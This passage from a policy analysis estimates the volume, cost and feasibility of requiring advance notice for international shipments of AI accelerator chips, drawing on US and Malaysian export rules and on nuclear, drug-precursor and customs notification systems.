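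**A parcel in someone's luggage.** Semafor recounts a *Wall Street Journal* report about a student who was paid $600 to carry six Nvidia chips through Singapore customs. A definition based on transport papers would not cover this, because a suitcase has none. The working definition does cover it, but six H100s would fall below a limit of 16. To catch such parcels, the rule would have to add up what different couriers carried to the same recipient. Even then, a smuggler might not file the notice.

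Some consumer graphics cards sold to gamers can also run AI models. AleksandarK notes in *China Circumvents US Restrictions, Still Acquiring NVIDIA GPUs* that American restrictions in November 2023 covered exports to China of one such card, the GeForce RTX 4090. Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its counts, though it notes that some AI practitioners use them. It also leaves out the L40, a cheaper data-center GPU whose sales one analyst expected to reach $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, that would be 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

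Suppose the rule covered 2 million gaming cards a year. If each sale to a gamer required a notice, these cards would produce more notices than all the eight-chip servers in the table. If the duty ended at delivery to a shop or distributor, and each delivery contained 500 cards, there would be only 4,000 notices. A determined buyer could then collect cards from many shops without triggering a notice, but if each card had a quarter of an H100's computing power, the buyer would need 64 to reach the MIRI limit.

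Shippers also need to know which products the rule covers. Customs codes are too broad for this because, according to World Trade Atlas, they cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. Extending the rule to all servers would avoid that problem but create a heavy burden. *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* (Lee and Li, 2026) reports a forecast of 4.89 million server shipments for the last quarter of 2026 alone, and most of those servers presumably contain no accelerators. The rule would need its own list of models or a technical limit, such as one based on total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in American export controls.

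### Are there too many movements?

The premise that there are too many movements looks strong if each accelerator needs its own notice. That would mean twelve million notices a year, 24 times the number of nuclear transfers that states reported to the IAEA. One notice per eight-chip server would still mean three times the nuclear figure, but one per rack would mean only about a third of that figure.

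If each consignment needs only one notice, the premise mostly fails for bulk deliveries. Even if each accelerator makes three journeys, these deliveries would need about 10,000 notices a year, or 2% of the nuclear figure. Adding 150,000 small orders and 52,000 grouped repairs brings the total to about 212,000, still less than half the nuclear figure. The nuclear figure counts reports made after the fact, so the comparison shows only that the volume would not be unprecedented.

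Parts shipped one at a time, for individual repairs and retail sales of graphics cards, could add nearly 3 million notices. Most of these shipments would contain too few accelerators, or accelerators too weak, to matter for a large training run. Requiring notice of every shipment is therefore a poor rule if it covers them.

Individual chips can still be tracked if each consignment counts as one shipment. A notice for 50 racks can include a file of 3,600 serial numbers, which the sender's software can produce and the recipient's software can check on arrival. The number of notices for bulk deliveries can therefore stay in the thousands, while the body receiving them still learns which accelerators went where.

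## Notice and reporting rules already applied to AI chips

The United States and Malaysia already require companies to announce or report some movements of AI chips. These rules don't cover every shipment, and each set is run by a single government. But they apply to the same products as an international scheme would, so they are a closer comparison than the rules for nerve agents or reactor fuel.

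### Notified Advanced Computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of commercial technology, tightened its limits on chips for China in October 2023. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). A company that uses it needs no licence but must notify BIS at least 25 days before exporting.

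The exception applies to exports to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and to companies headquartered in any of those places. According to BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, a chip is ineligible if it exceeds the highest performance limit and its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. This excludes the H100. A data-center chip slightly below the limit can qualify, and so can a gaming card above it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the notice requirement as applying to a small number of high-end gaming chips.

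The notice identifies the exporter, the buyer and the other parties, and gives the quantity and value of the goods. It also includes the chip's total processing performance (TPP), its performance density (roughly, TPP divided by the area of the silicon) and a data sheet that shows how the maker markets the chip. The exporter must have a written purchase order before shipping.

The NAC notice is close to a licence, despite its name. The exporter files it on the government's licensing website, using the licence application form with "NAC" written in one of the boxes. BIS then has 25 days to decide whether to demand a full licence application. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* reports that BIS told exporters it could refuse a chip because of the quantity, the buyer or the intended use, even if the chip met every technical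 condition. For the same reason, BIS declined to publish a list of eligible chips. A company must file its own notice even if BIS has already approved a competitor's notice for the same chip.

An exporter also cannot ship just because the government has not replied. On the 25th day, the government's tracking website shows either a confirmation number, which the exporter needs for its customs filing, or a refusal. The main advantage over a licence is therefore the deadline, but the 25-day count pauses if Congress fails to fund the government. The federal shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, so a notice registered on 20 September would have cleared on 27 November instead of 15 October. If the rule had required only notice, the goods could have left on time, though perhaps no official would have read the notice.

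One NAC notice can cover many shipments if they contain the same product, go to the same end user and stay within the quantity and value in the notice. For example, an exporter could file one notice for 6,000 gaming cards and send a Chinese workstation maker 500 a month for a year. BIS would learn the total before the first shipment left, but it would not learn from the notice when each later shipment was due. The quantity can be an estimate of future sales, so the exporter has a reason to guess high to avoid filing again. If it delivered only 4,000 cards, an official comparing the notice with the deliveries would have to find out whether the other 2,000 had gone missing or had never been sold. A system that matches deliveries to notices would therefore need at least a short message for each shipment, even if a blanket notice supplied the other details.

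BIS is stricter about who can be named. According to BIS's *License exceptions*, each notice may list only one end user, one final recipient and at most six products, and no distributor may take part. BIS recommends one model per notice. The ban on distributors would exclude the trader in Singapore who resells 400 accelerators while they are in the air. The ban suits a scheme for a few products and one group of countries but would be hard to apply worldwide, because many smaller buyers get their servers from distributors.

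In 2024, BIS moved the cases that need no notice into a separate exception called Advanced Computing Authorized. *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)* (2024), a bulletin for exporters, explains that these include transfers within China. An exporter must therefore notify BIS before shipping 500 eligible cards to Shenzhen, but if the cards later go to a new owner in Beijing, that transfer needs no notice.

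The NAC exception was still in BIS guidance in August 2026, so exporters have had a notice procedure for some AI chips for about three years. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences to supply companies headquartered in China unless an exception was available. BIS does not seem to have published how many NAC notices it has received or refused.

For more powerful chips, the United States requires more than a notice. Under its January 2026 rule on sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, each exporter needs a licence for its sales. A qualified outside laboratory must also check every shipment before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the hardware matches the description in the licence application. Arranging this test is much more work than sending a message, so a company that can do it can presumably also send notice of each shipment.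 However, these exporters get access to a large market that would otherwise be closed to them, while a company that moves racks between two of its own buildings would get nothing in return for the paperwork.

### Malaysia's 30-day notice

Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced its rule in July 2025. The press release covered all exports of high-performance American AI chips, including those that only passed through the country, but the directive requires 30 days' notice only if the exporter knows or reasonably suspects that the chips are meant for a restricted use. The directive relies on a "catch-all" clause in Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, which lets the government control goods not on its list of sensitive items.

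A rule that covers every export is very different from one that applies only to suspicious orders. Suppose a company in Johor sells 20 eight-chip servers to a buyer in Jakarta. Under the first rule, the company has to notify the ministry whoever the buyer is. Under the second, it can ship the servers the next morning without notifying the ministry if nothing about the order looks odd.

A rule that requires notice only of suspicious shipments would probably produce few notices. An honest exporter who suspects a buyer will often cancel the sale, and a dishonest one is unlikely to report its suspicions. The rule may still help prosecutors who find incriminating messages, because they can charge the exporter with failing to notify, but they have to prove what the exporter knew or suspected. If every shipment required notice, they would only need to prove that the chips were shipped and that nobody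 filed a notice.

The ministry's later statements are closer to the press release. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the ministry said in November 2026 that the permits introduced in July 2025 cover American AI chips exported from, re-exported from or moved through Malaysia. It was also checking whether chips imported by a company called Speedmatrix had later left the country lawfully.

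If every export needs a permit, officials can look up whether Speedmatrix or a later owner obtained one. If nobody did, the chips should still be in Malaysia, but inspectors would have to visit and count them to confirm it. Under the narrower rule, officials would learn almost nothing from the absence of a notice, because the exporter might have had no suspicions.

In the same month, the United States named Malaysia as one of five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. This is weak evidence about how well Malaysia's permit rule works, because BIS did not publish a test of the rule and the other four countries have different rules. But it does suggest that the rule had not settled American concerns after about 16 months.

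### The American rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers applications case by case. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the company sending or transferring the chips meets certain reporting requirements.

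Suppose an American cloud company and a Malaysian telephone company own neighbouring data centers in Johor, and each orders 20 identical racks. The American company's supplier has to report the shipment, while the Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence and wait. The hardware and the route are the same, so BIS is using the owner's nationality to judge the risk of diversion.

The supplier reports through what BIS calls an "Exclusion Note", and the agency warns that the instructions may change. A note that arrives before the racks leave works as advance notice without a licence, which is very close to the nuclear rule. If it arrives afterwards, BIS can still investigate a false claim about the owner, but the racks will already be in Johor.

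Older American rules rely on reports filed after export. BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification* requires such a report for powerful computers sent to certain countries. The exporter must report the date, end user, carrier, air waybill number and serial numbers by the end of the following month, so a report on goods that left on 20 May would be due on 30 June. These details are nearly all that a notice for AI racks would need, and exporters have been supplying them for many years. The procedure is outdated, since exporters must send the report by courier to a room in Washington.

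Another rule requires factories that make advanced chips to report every three months how many they sold to each authorised chip designer. Each report is due within 30 days of the end of the period. A sale on 20 May falls in the May to July period, so BIS might not learn of it until 30 August. The reports are meant to reveal unfamiliar companies ordering powerful chips. They leave out sales to designers on an approved list, which includes Nvidia, so they cannot serve as a count of the world's accelerators.

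The November rule included a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already in transit when it took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An international agreement requiring 14 days' notice would need a similar provision, because some accelerators would already be on ships or aeroplanes on its first day, too late for their senders to give notice.

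The other main part of the rule covers remote access to computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

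Exporters now need a licence when they know that chips will go to a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Data centers that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between two buildings. The rule exempts recommendation systems like those used by online shops.

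The licence requirement can also begin long after delivery. For example, a data center in Thailand with 10,000 H100s could rent 500 of them to a Chinese company in January and 900 in June, crossing the limit without moving any chips. A perfect record of shipments would still show 10,000 H100s in the right building. BIS needs to know who the data center's customers are to detect the change, so the rule requires exporters and data centers to investigate their customers' ownership.

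### How many chips the limits allow

TPP allows one limit to cover many kinds of chip. It is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it operates on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit values, so its TPP is about 15,832. With 16-bit values it does half as many operations, but each counts for twice as much, so the result is the same. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations that skip some of the zeros in a table of numbers. The American rule excludes these speeds, so an exporter that used them by mistake would report twice the correct TPP.

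The 12 million TPP in the November rule equals about 760 H100s. BIS set another limit in the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system it published in January 2025. Its exception for small purchases allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule removes most of it.

The table compares these limits with the one in the MIRI draft. The last column shows how long the chips would take to complete the smallest training run the draft forbids, at the efficiency its drafters assume.

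| Limit | TPP | H100s | Racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs | Time for the forbidden run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chips outside a monitored facility, MIRI draft | 253,000 | 16 | 0.1 | 2 years |
| Computing supplied to restricted customers, November 2026 rule | 12,000,000 | 758 | 4.2 | 15 days |
| Yearly purchases by one recipient, 2025 exception | 26,900,000 | 1,699 | 9.4 | 7 days |

The American limits are 47 and 106 times as high as the MIRI limit because they have a different purpose. American officials wanted to keep large amounts of computing power from a few countries without licensing every small sale elsewhere, while the MIRI drafters wanted to make one forbidden training run impractical for anyone. A notice rule that used an American limit would exempt most small buyers, including all shipments of single eight-chip servers, which could otherwise account for most of the notices. It would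 also let a laboratory acquire enough chips for the forbidden run without notice of any shipment.

The three limits also count different things. The MIRI limit applies to chips in one place, the November limit to computing power supplied to a group of customers, and the 2025 limit to purchases over a year. A limit on purchases is the easiest to apply to shipments, but somebody has to keep a running total. Suppose one distributor sells a laboratory 1,000 H100s in March, and another sells it 1,000 more in September. Each sale is well below 1,700, and neither distributor can tell that the laboratory has exceeded the limit unless the laboratory says so. An office could add up the sales, but only if it knew about all of them, including the small ones.

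The nuclear system uses accounting reports for this. For chips, a simple solution would be to require notice of every shipment above a low limit, such as 16 H100-equivalents, and reserve closer checks for buyers whose yearly total passes a much higher limit. The exception in the 2025 Diffusion Rule might have shown how well a yearly allowance works, but BIS never enforced the rule.

Any limit in TPP will also need updating. If the next generation of racks is three times as powerful as the Blackwell racks in the table, 12 million TPP will be less than a rack and a half. BIS can update its rules fairly quickly. It split NAC within six months of creating it, and it decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it. A treaty is usually much slower to amend, so any such number would be better placed in a technical annex that members can update without renegotiating the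 whole agreement.

### From a national office to an international one

These rules are decent evidence that companies can supply the information a notice needs. Companies already give the parties, quantity, value and computing power on American forms, and in some cases serial numbers. The notice periods of 25 and 30 days are longer than the 14 days in the MIRI draft. Many AI racks go into buildings that take months to prepare, so their buyers can probably accept such a wait if they can order early.

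The evidence about volume is much weaker. The count of NAC notices is missing, and none of these rules covers the largest flow of chips, which is to American data centers. The American rules on shipments to China and Southeast Asia do not apply when a finished rack enters the United States or moves within it.

National rules also avoid the hardest part of the nuclear system, matching reports from two governments. Under NAC, the exporter notifies BIS, receives a number and enters it in its American customs filing. Officials can then match the notice to the filing because both records belong to one government. No Chinese office reports to BIS that the chips have arrived. NAC is therefore most like the reporting of nuclear transfers within one country, which are much easier to match than transfers between countries. Even if NAC worked perfectly for years, it would not show whether American and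 Chinese records of the same delivery would agree.

An exporter files with BIS because it would otherwise need a licence, which it might not get, and could be prosecuted for shipping without one. An international body could not refuse licences or prosecute companies itself, so it would depend on each government to pass a law, collect the notices and punish firms that did not file. The United States can extend its rules to foreign companies because most advanced chips depend on American technology, but it cannot easily make China report the chips that Chinese factories produce for Chinese buyers.

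Still, an international body might not need a new form for every cross-border shipment. BIS told exporters in 2023 that they must file an electronic export record for hardware containing advanced AI chips, whatever the destination, even for shipments worth less than $2,500, which are normally exempt. For conventional weapons, BIS already takes the data for its international reports from such records, so exporters have nothing extra to file. A government could do the same for AI chips and forward the relevant fields to the international body. However, these records often arrive only hours before departure, so exporters would have to file earlier to give two weeks' notice. The method would also miss domestic deliveries, which have no export record.

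## What filing and checking the notices would cost

The sender has to write each notice, the body that receives it has to compare it with the recipient's report, and the goods may have to sit in a warehouse until the notice period ends. The wait could easily take more time than the paperwork, though the paperwork is the most visible burden.

### Writing the notice

According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the standard export application takes an estimated 29.7 minutes to complete and an ordinary electronic export record takes 3. Exporters file NAC notices on that same application form, so half an hour is a reasonable guess for a notice that someone prepares carefully. A notice might take closer to three minutes if a company's shipping software filled in most of the form.

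The table applies both figures to sales of 10 million accelerators a year.

| One notice for each | Notices a year | Hours at 29.7 minutes | Hours at 3 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accelerator | 10,000,000 | 4,950,000 | 500,000 |
| Rack | 139,000 | 68,800 | 6,950 |
| Consignment of 50 racks | 2,800 | 1,390 | 140 |

If each notice takes half an hour to file and a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, filing one for every accelerator would take 2,750 people. Filing one for every rack would take 38 people worldwide, and filing one for every 50-rack consignment would take less than one. A more realistic mix of bulk deliveries, small orders and grouped repairs would require about 212,000 notices a year and 58 people to file them. If recipients also had to confirm each delivery, and each confirmation took half an hour, the total would rise to 117 people.

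A chip notice might take longer than BIS's average because of the serial numbers. The factory's software already holds these and can export them as a file, which saves the ten hours a clerk would need to type 3,600 of them for a single consignment, at ten seconds each. But a small distributor that buys ten used servers from a bankrupt start-up may have no such file, and might have to open the machines to read the labels.

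Filing a notice might also take much less time. A server maker that sends racks to the same cloud company every week already has the buyer's name, the address, the model and the quantity in its order system. Only the date and the serial numbers change, and a program can fill in both. In that case, most of the cost is in connecting the company's software to the receiving body's, which the company has to do only once.

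Companies that ship too rarely to justify this could pay a specialist. According to *Customs declarants and declaration volumes for international trade in 2025* (2026), 4,880 declarants submitted all 91.3 million customs declarations that Britain cleared in 2025. They averaged about 18,700 each, or 75 every working day, presumably because many traders leave the job to couriers and customs agents. Those couriers and agents could add a chip notice to the papers they already prepare.

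### Matching the two reports

The receiving body then has to match each notice with the recipient's confirmation. The IAEA's software matches about 95% of nuclear transfers within a country and 25% of those between countries. With 139,000 rack notices, a 95% rate would leave about 7,000 for a person to sort out, and a 25% rate about 104,000. If each took an hour, the body would need 4 people for the smaller number and 58 for the larger.

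With one notice per accelerator, the lower match rate would leave 7.5 million cases a year. Handling them would take more than 4,000 people, while the IAEA has a total staff of about 2,500. The match rate therefore matters at least as much as the length of the form, and it depends largely on choices an agreement's drafters can make.

Gilligan and colleagues recommend a single set of material codes for everyone, because nuclear facilities in the same country sometimes use different codes for the same material. They also want states to replace paper reports with software that warns of errors before a report leaves the country. If a facility enters a code that does not exist, its staff can then correct it in a minute. Otherwise, an official in Vienna would have to write to the government, which would have to write to the facility.

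They also recommend that each government keep one permanent email address for questions about unmatched transfers, so that a query still reaches somebody after the responsible official has changed jobs. The governments at the Oak Ridge meeting wanted the IAEA to tell them what kind of error had prevented a match, because a list of failures does not help a state avoid repeating them.

The sender's and recipient's reports should be easier to match for chips than for uranium, whose measured weight can differ between scales. Both parties should count the same 72 accelerators in a rack. Each accelerator also has a serial number from its maker, so the recipient has no reason to relabel it. If the recipient's confirmation also quotes the reference number of the sender's notice, software can pair the two reports without guessing.

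But requiring serial numbers to match exactly could cause many false alarms. Suppose one number in a thousand is wrong, perhaps because a technician replaced a faulty board after the factory had created the file. If these errors are scattered at random, a rack of 72 chips has a 93% chance of having none (0.999^72), while a consignment of 3,600 has less than a 3% chance (0.999^3600). A program that rejected any report with an error would therefore reject nearly every large consignment, though it would pass most single racks.

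The solution is to pair the reports by reference number and then list the accelerators whose entries don't match. At the same error rate, 10 million accelerators would produce about 10,000 wrong numbers a year, however many notices covered them. If each took an hour to explain, six people could do the work. Errors would probably also come in groups. If a faulty scanner dropped the last digit from every label in a rack, one phone call would explain all 72 wrong numbers.

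An international office should therefore do much better than 25%, though no one has tested this with real notices from two governments. Voluntary filing would still leave gaps, as it does in the nuclear records. If China reported only some of the accelerators it received, the software would correctly flag the rest, and more staff would not close those gaps.

### Waiting

The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice, the American NAC procedure 25 and Malaysia's rule 30. None of these periods needs to delay a delivery if the seller knows the buyer early enough. An advanced chip typically takes about three months to fabricate, and must then be packaged and assembled into boards and racks. A cloud company that has ordered 50 racks for a new building knows where they will go well before they are built. The server maker can send the notice while it is still assembling the racks, so finished racks don't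 have to wait for the 14 days to pass.

Sales from stock are different because the goods are ready to ship. Suppose a distributor in Dubai has 20 eight-chip servers in a warehouse, and a company in Nairobi orders them on a Monday. The servers could otherwise leave on Wednesday, but under the rule they would have to stay in Dubai for two weeks or a month.

An employee paid $100 an hour could write the notice in half an hour, for $50. Delaying the shipment would cost more. At $31,000 per accelerator, the price of an H100 in the MIRI draft, these servers are worth about $5 million. If the money tied up in them costs 10% a year, a delay would cost about $19,000 for 14 days, $34,000 for 25 days and $41,000 for 30 days. The buyer also loses the use of the machines. If it could rent out each accelerator for $2 an hour, a 14-day delay would cost it about $108,000 in revenue, or 2% of the purchase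 price.

Waiting periods can also add up. If each factory could give notice only after the chips arrived, a GPU that makes three journeys on its way to a data center would spend at least 42 days waiting under a 14-day rule and 90 days under a 30-day rule. The drafters could avoid this by letting a company give notice of a journey before it has the goods. Under the 14-day rule, a rack factory that expects 7,200 GPUs on 1 May and plans to ship 100 racks on 20 May could send its notice on 6 May, while it is still building the racks.

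Serial numbers are a problem because on 6 May the factory may not know which GPUs will pass their final tests, or which rack each one will go into. If the notice had to list every serial number 14 days ahead, manufacturers would have to hold finished racks for two weeks, for bulk orders as well as stock sales. It would be better to require the parties, the quantity and the date 14 days ahead, and the serial numbers when the truck leaves.

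### When plans change

A scheme also has to allow corrections, since flights run late and buyers change their minds. The main question is whether a correction restarts the 14 days.

If a storm delays a shipment from 20 May to 23 May, the sender should be able to change the date without a new waiting period, since the delay doesn't affect inspectors if they hear about it before they travel. If the sender wants to ship earlier than it announced, it should still have to wait until 14 days after the original notice. The sender can also correct the notice to reduce the quantity, but a larger quantity needs a new notice for the extra accelerators, because otherwise a smuggler could announce 8 and ship 800.

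A change of recipient should always restart the notice period, because the recipient's identity is the main thing an inspector would want to check. Changes of route are harder to classify. If a plane stops in Frankfurt instead of Paris, the goods still reach the same building, and the sender can correct the existing notice. If the goods will spend a week in a warehouse in a third country, the stop is a separate delivery and needs its own notice.

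Customs authorities already deal with cargo that ends up somewhere unexpected. In 2025, according to *Updates: Safety and security declarations*, the British government added instructions for handling a "diversion" of goods declared in the European Union's advance cargo system. In customs language, the word usually means that a ship or plane has to go to a different port or airport. A chip agreement would need separate terms for this and for illegal diversion, or an airline that rerouted a flight because of bad weather might be treated as a suspect.

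Restarting the 14-day wait too often would be expensive. Suppose that one in five of the 139,000 rack notices needs a correction. If each correction takes the sender three minutes, the 27,800 corrections take about 1,400 hours a year. If each correction restarts the wait, about 2 million accelerators stand idle for another 14 days, which costs about $240 million at the same price and interest rate as before.

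Sellers could abuse generous rules on corrections to avoid waiting. A distributor with 100 servers might send notices for five possible buyers, each for all 100, and cancel four of them once it has made a sale. The receiving body would have notices for 500 servers when only 100 exist, and inspectors could waste a trip on a delivery that was never likely. Barring companies from having open notices for more accelerators than they hold or have on order would prevent most of this.

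### Customs systems that screen by machine

American exporters must already file electronic records of their shipments, two hours before departure for goods sent by air and 24 hours before loading for goods sent by sea. PolicyRisk's *Census Bureau Seeks OK to Keep Export Data System Rolling* puts the total at about 16.8 million records a year, which take exporters some 838,000 hours at three minutes each. Filing 212,000 chip notices would add 1.3% to the number of records. Even one notice per accelerator would add only 60%.

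Since the early 2000s, the US customs service has also required shipping lines to send details of containers bound for American ports 24 hours before loading them abroad, which lets officials stop a suspicious container before it is on a ship. A day is enough for software to pick out odd cargo and for staff already at the port to open it. An inspector flying in from another continent would often arrive too late, so arms-control agreements set long notice periods to allow time for travel.

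The largest of these systems, the European Union's Import Control System 2 (ICS2), received 373.5 million filing messages in 2024 for air cargo and air mail alone, or about a million a day, according to the European Commission. Under the 212,000 estimate, a year of chip notices would equal about five hours of those messages. One notice for every accelerator would equal about ten days. The comparison is rough because a single parcel can produce more than one message, but the difference in scale is too large for that to matter much.

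According to the European Commission's *Import Control System 2*, someone in the supply chain has to file a minimum set of data about a parcel before an airline loads it, and the full declaration must follow before the parcel arrives. This is much like sending the quantity of accelerators early and the serial numbers later. Customs authorities analyse the risk and can ask for more information, order the carrier to screen the parcel or tell the carrier not to load it. The carrier has to answer before the analysis can continue.

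With a million messages a day, software presumably passes nearly all of them without an official seeing them. ICS2 has a list of "stop words", descriptions too vague for a customs declaration. A chip system could likewise reject a notice for "computer parts" within seconds and request the model number, without involving an official. A missing filing can also alert officials to a problem. One of the Commission's examples from 2025 is a suspected alcohol-tax fraud in Denmark that came to light because nobody had filed the safety declaration.

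Authorities physically check very little of what enters Europe. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs* reports that they checked one imported item in 15,385 for compliance with product rules in 2025, compared with one in 4,926 in 2022. The number of checks rose from about 305,000 to about 390,000, but imports grew much faster, from 1.5 billion items to nearly 6 billion. These checks cover things like toy safety and have little to do with ICS2, but they show that the share checked falls when filings grow much faster than staff. An office for AI chips would be in a far better position, because it would handle only about 10,000 bulk consignments a year. Inspecting 2% of them in person would take 200 visits, as many as the OPCW's inspectors made to industrial sites in 2024.

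The hard part of ICS2 was getting everyone to connect to it. The first stage, for post and express parcels, opened in March 2021. Sea carriers joined from late 2024, and road and rail carriers were supposed to follow by September 2025. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), eight member states and the United Kingdom, on behalf of Northern Ireland, obtained extensions until the end of that year because their systems or companies weren't ready. Some firms had trouble registering for access. Every member state was using ICS2 by the end of 2025, but some road and rail operators had until the end of May 2026 to file through a linked transit system.

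A system for AI chips would have far fewer users at the start of the supply chain, where a handful of companies package nearly all accelerators, than at the other end, among distributors, repair firms and small data centers. It would also have to connect governments that share no customs law, and no central body could start legal proceedings against them. The European Commission did this in 2025 against 14 member states over failings in other customs systems. A worldwide system may therefore take more than five years to get from its first users to its last, although a version for the largest manufacturers could start much sooner.

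### Drug precursors, where officials answer

Customs software can clear a parcel without human input, but governments that export drug precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, notify the importing country's government, which can object. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors compliance with the UN drug treaties, has run an online system for these notices since 2006. Many of the chemicals also have ordinary uses. Pseudoephedrine, for instance, is both a cold medicine and a starting material for methamphetamine.

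Under a 1988 convention, an importing country can demand notice of every shipment of listed chemicals before it leaves, and the exporting country must then provide it. By November 2024, 122 governments had made this demand. In the year before that, 65 exporting countries and territories sent about 34,400 notices, or 94 a day. UN News (2026) reports more than 34,000 planned shipments for 2025, so the number seems stable. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) gives a lower figure of nearly 28,000 shipments for 2024, perhaps partly because some shipments never left after notice was sent.

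The drug system is the best precedent for chip notices that a person has to review. It is about a sixth of the size needed for 212,000 notices, but more than three times the size needed for bulk chip consignments alone. Governments could therefore have officials check every bulk consignment, and leave small orders and repairs to software, without exceeding the workload the drug system already handles.

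Importing governments objected to 8% of the notices (about 2,750) in the year to November 2024, up from 5% the year before. Most objections were for administrative reasons, and officials later released the majority of the shipments after finding no evidence of a crime. At the same rate, 212,000 chip notices would lead to about 17,000 objections a year. If each took an hour to handle, the work would require nine or ten officials, but companies would also have expensive goods held up over faulty paperwork. Under a pure notice rule, though, an objection would only start an inquiry, and the racks could leave in the meantime.

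According to INCB's 2025 presentation, governments have viewed 85% of the roughly 500,000 notices sent since 2006, leaving about 75,000 unopened. INCB is particularly concerned about importing authorities in Africa, some of which have access to the system but do not regularly check it for notices. When an exporting government hears no objection, the importing authority may have reviewed the notice and accepted the shipment, or it may never have opened the notice. A chip scheme could at least provide a receipt when someone opens a notice, and forward unopened notices to a second office after a few days.

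Even a notice that somebody reads may not prevent diversion. In 2024, INCB became suspicious of a shipment to Libya that France had announced, containing 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. After meetings with the countries involved, it concluded that someone had probably diverted the chemicals within the European Union. But in 2025, the system helped stop three tonnes of a fentanyl ingredient, enough to make at least 1.4 tonnes of the drug.

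Officials can judge precursor shipments more easily because governments estimate how much of some chemicals their country needs each year. If a government estimates that its country needs 10 tonnes of pseudoephedrine and the notices for the year already add up to 12, INCB asks why. By November 2024, 185 governments had supplied at least one such estimate. But some estimates are more than ten years old, and others are so high that no realistic shipment would exceed them.

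For accelerators, electricity would be a better measure. If a 72-GPU rack draws 130 kilowatts, a data center with a 10-megawatt supply can run at most 76 of them. Software could add up the notices for that building and alert an official when the total reached 77. The explanation might be innocent, such as a new power line or the removal of old racks, but the official would need to ask about only one building and would know what to ask. As with the drug estimates, the check is useful only if somebody keeps the figures up to date.

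INCB also runs a voluntary system for chemicals that the convention does not list. Governments sent only about 2,400 notices through it between its launch in October 2022 and July 2025, compared with 30,000 to 35,000 a year through the compulsory system. Some of these chemicals, such as acetic acid, are very common industrial products, so the notices must cover only a tiny fraction of the trade. A voluntary scheme for AI chips would probably have similar gaps, and the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to join.

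### Radioactive goods

Notice of every shipment would sometimes make no sense, no matter how little it cost. *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (Nuclear News, 2026) gives the IAEA's estimate of 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material a year. Many are small packages for hospitals and factories. Molybdenum-99, which hospitals use to produce the tracer for many of their scans, loses half its radioactivity every 66 hours. If a supplier had to wait 14 days after preparing a package, only 3% of the molybdenum-99 would be left.

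The IAEA's guidance on trade in radioactive sources asks exporting countries to give advance notice only for the two most dangerous of five categories. These include the sources in some cancer-treatment machines, which could kill someone who handled them without protection. For the very strongest sources, the importing country should also give its consent before they leave, so the procedure involves a licence as well as a notice. A person has to read these notices, and leaving out the weaker sources keeps the number low enough for that to be possible.

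Shipments below a set limit on computing power, such as gaming cards and single repairs, could be exempt from advance notice. They would still need a simple record, to guard against large orders being split to stay under the limit. Judging by the American export record, this could take about three minutes per delivery.

### The total bill

These estimates allow a rough calculation of the cost. Suppose that 12 million accelerators a year require 212,000 notices, that the sender and recipient each spend half an hour on each notice, and that staff cost $100 an hour. Filing then costs about $21 million a year. If the software matches 25% of the reports and staff need an hour to check each of the rest, checking costs another $16 million a year and requires 88 people. If the software matches 95%, checking costs about $1 million a year and requires 6 people.

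Waiting would cost more than filing and checking the notices. If 10% of the accelerators are sales from stock that a 14-day rule holds up, the idle money alone would cost about $143 million a year. With the worse match rate, the total comes to about $180 million a year, or 0.05% of what 12 million accelerators would sell for at $31,000 each. Building the system would cost extra, but even $1 billion would be less than 0.3% of one year's sales.

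The conclusion would hold even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of three, which they easily could be. One notice per consignment would cost little compared with the goods. If every accelerator needed its own notice, the sender and recipient would each spend half an hour on it, at a combined cost of only about $100 per chip, but at the lower match rate the checking office would be larger than the IAEA. The premise that notices cost too much is therefore right about checking if every chip needs its own notice, and mostly wrong otherwise.

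Distributors whose business depends on delivering within a week or so would bear most of the waiting costs, while cloud companies that order months ahead would barely be affected. A three-day notice period for sales from stock would cut those costs from $143 million to about $31 million. It would also leave inspectors little time to travel, so it would suit small orders better than large ones.

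## What advance notice would and would not detect

Spending about $180 million a year on advance notices makes sense only if officials can use them in ways they couldn't use reports filed after delivery.

### What officials can do before the goods leave

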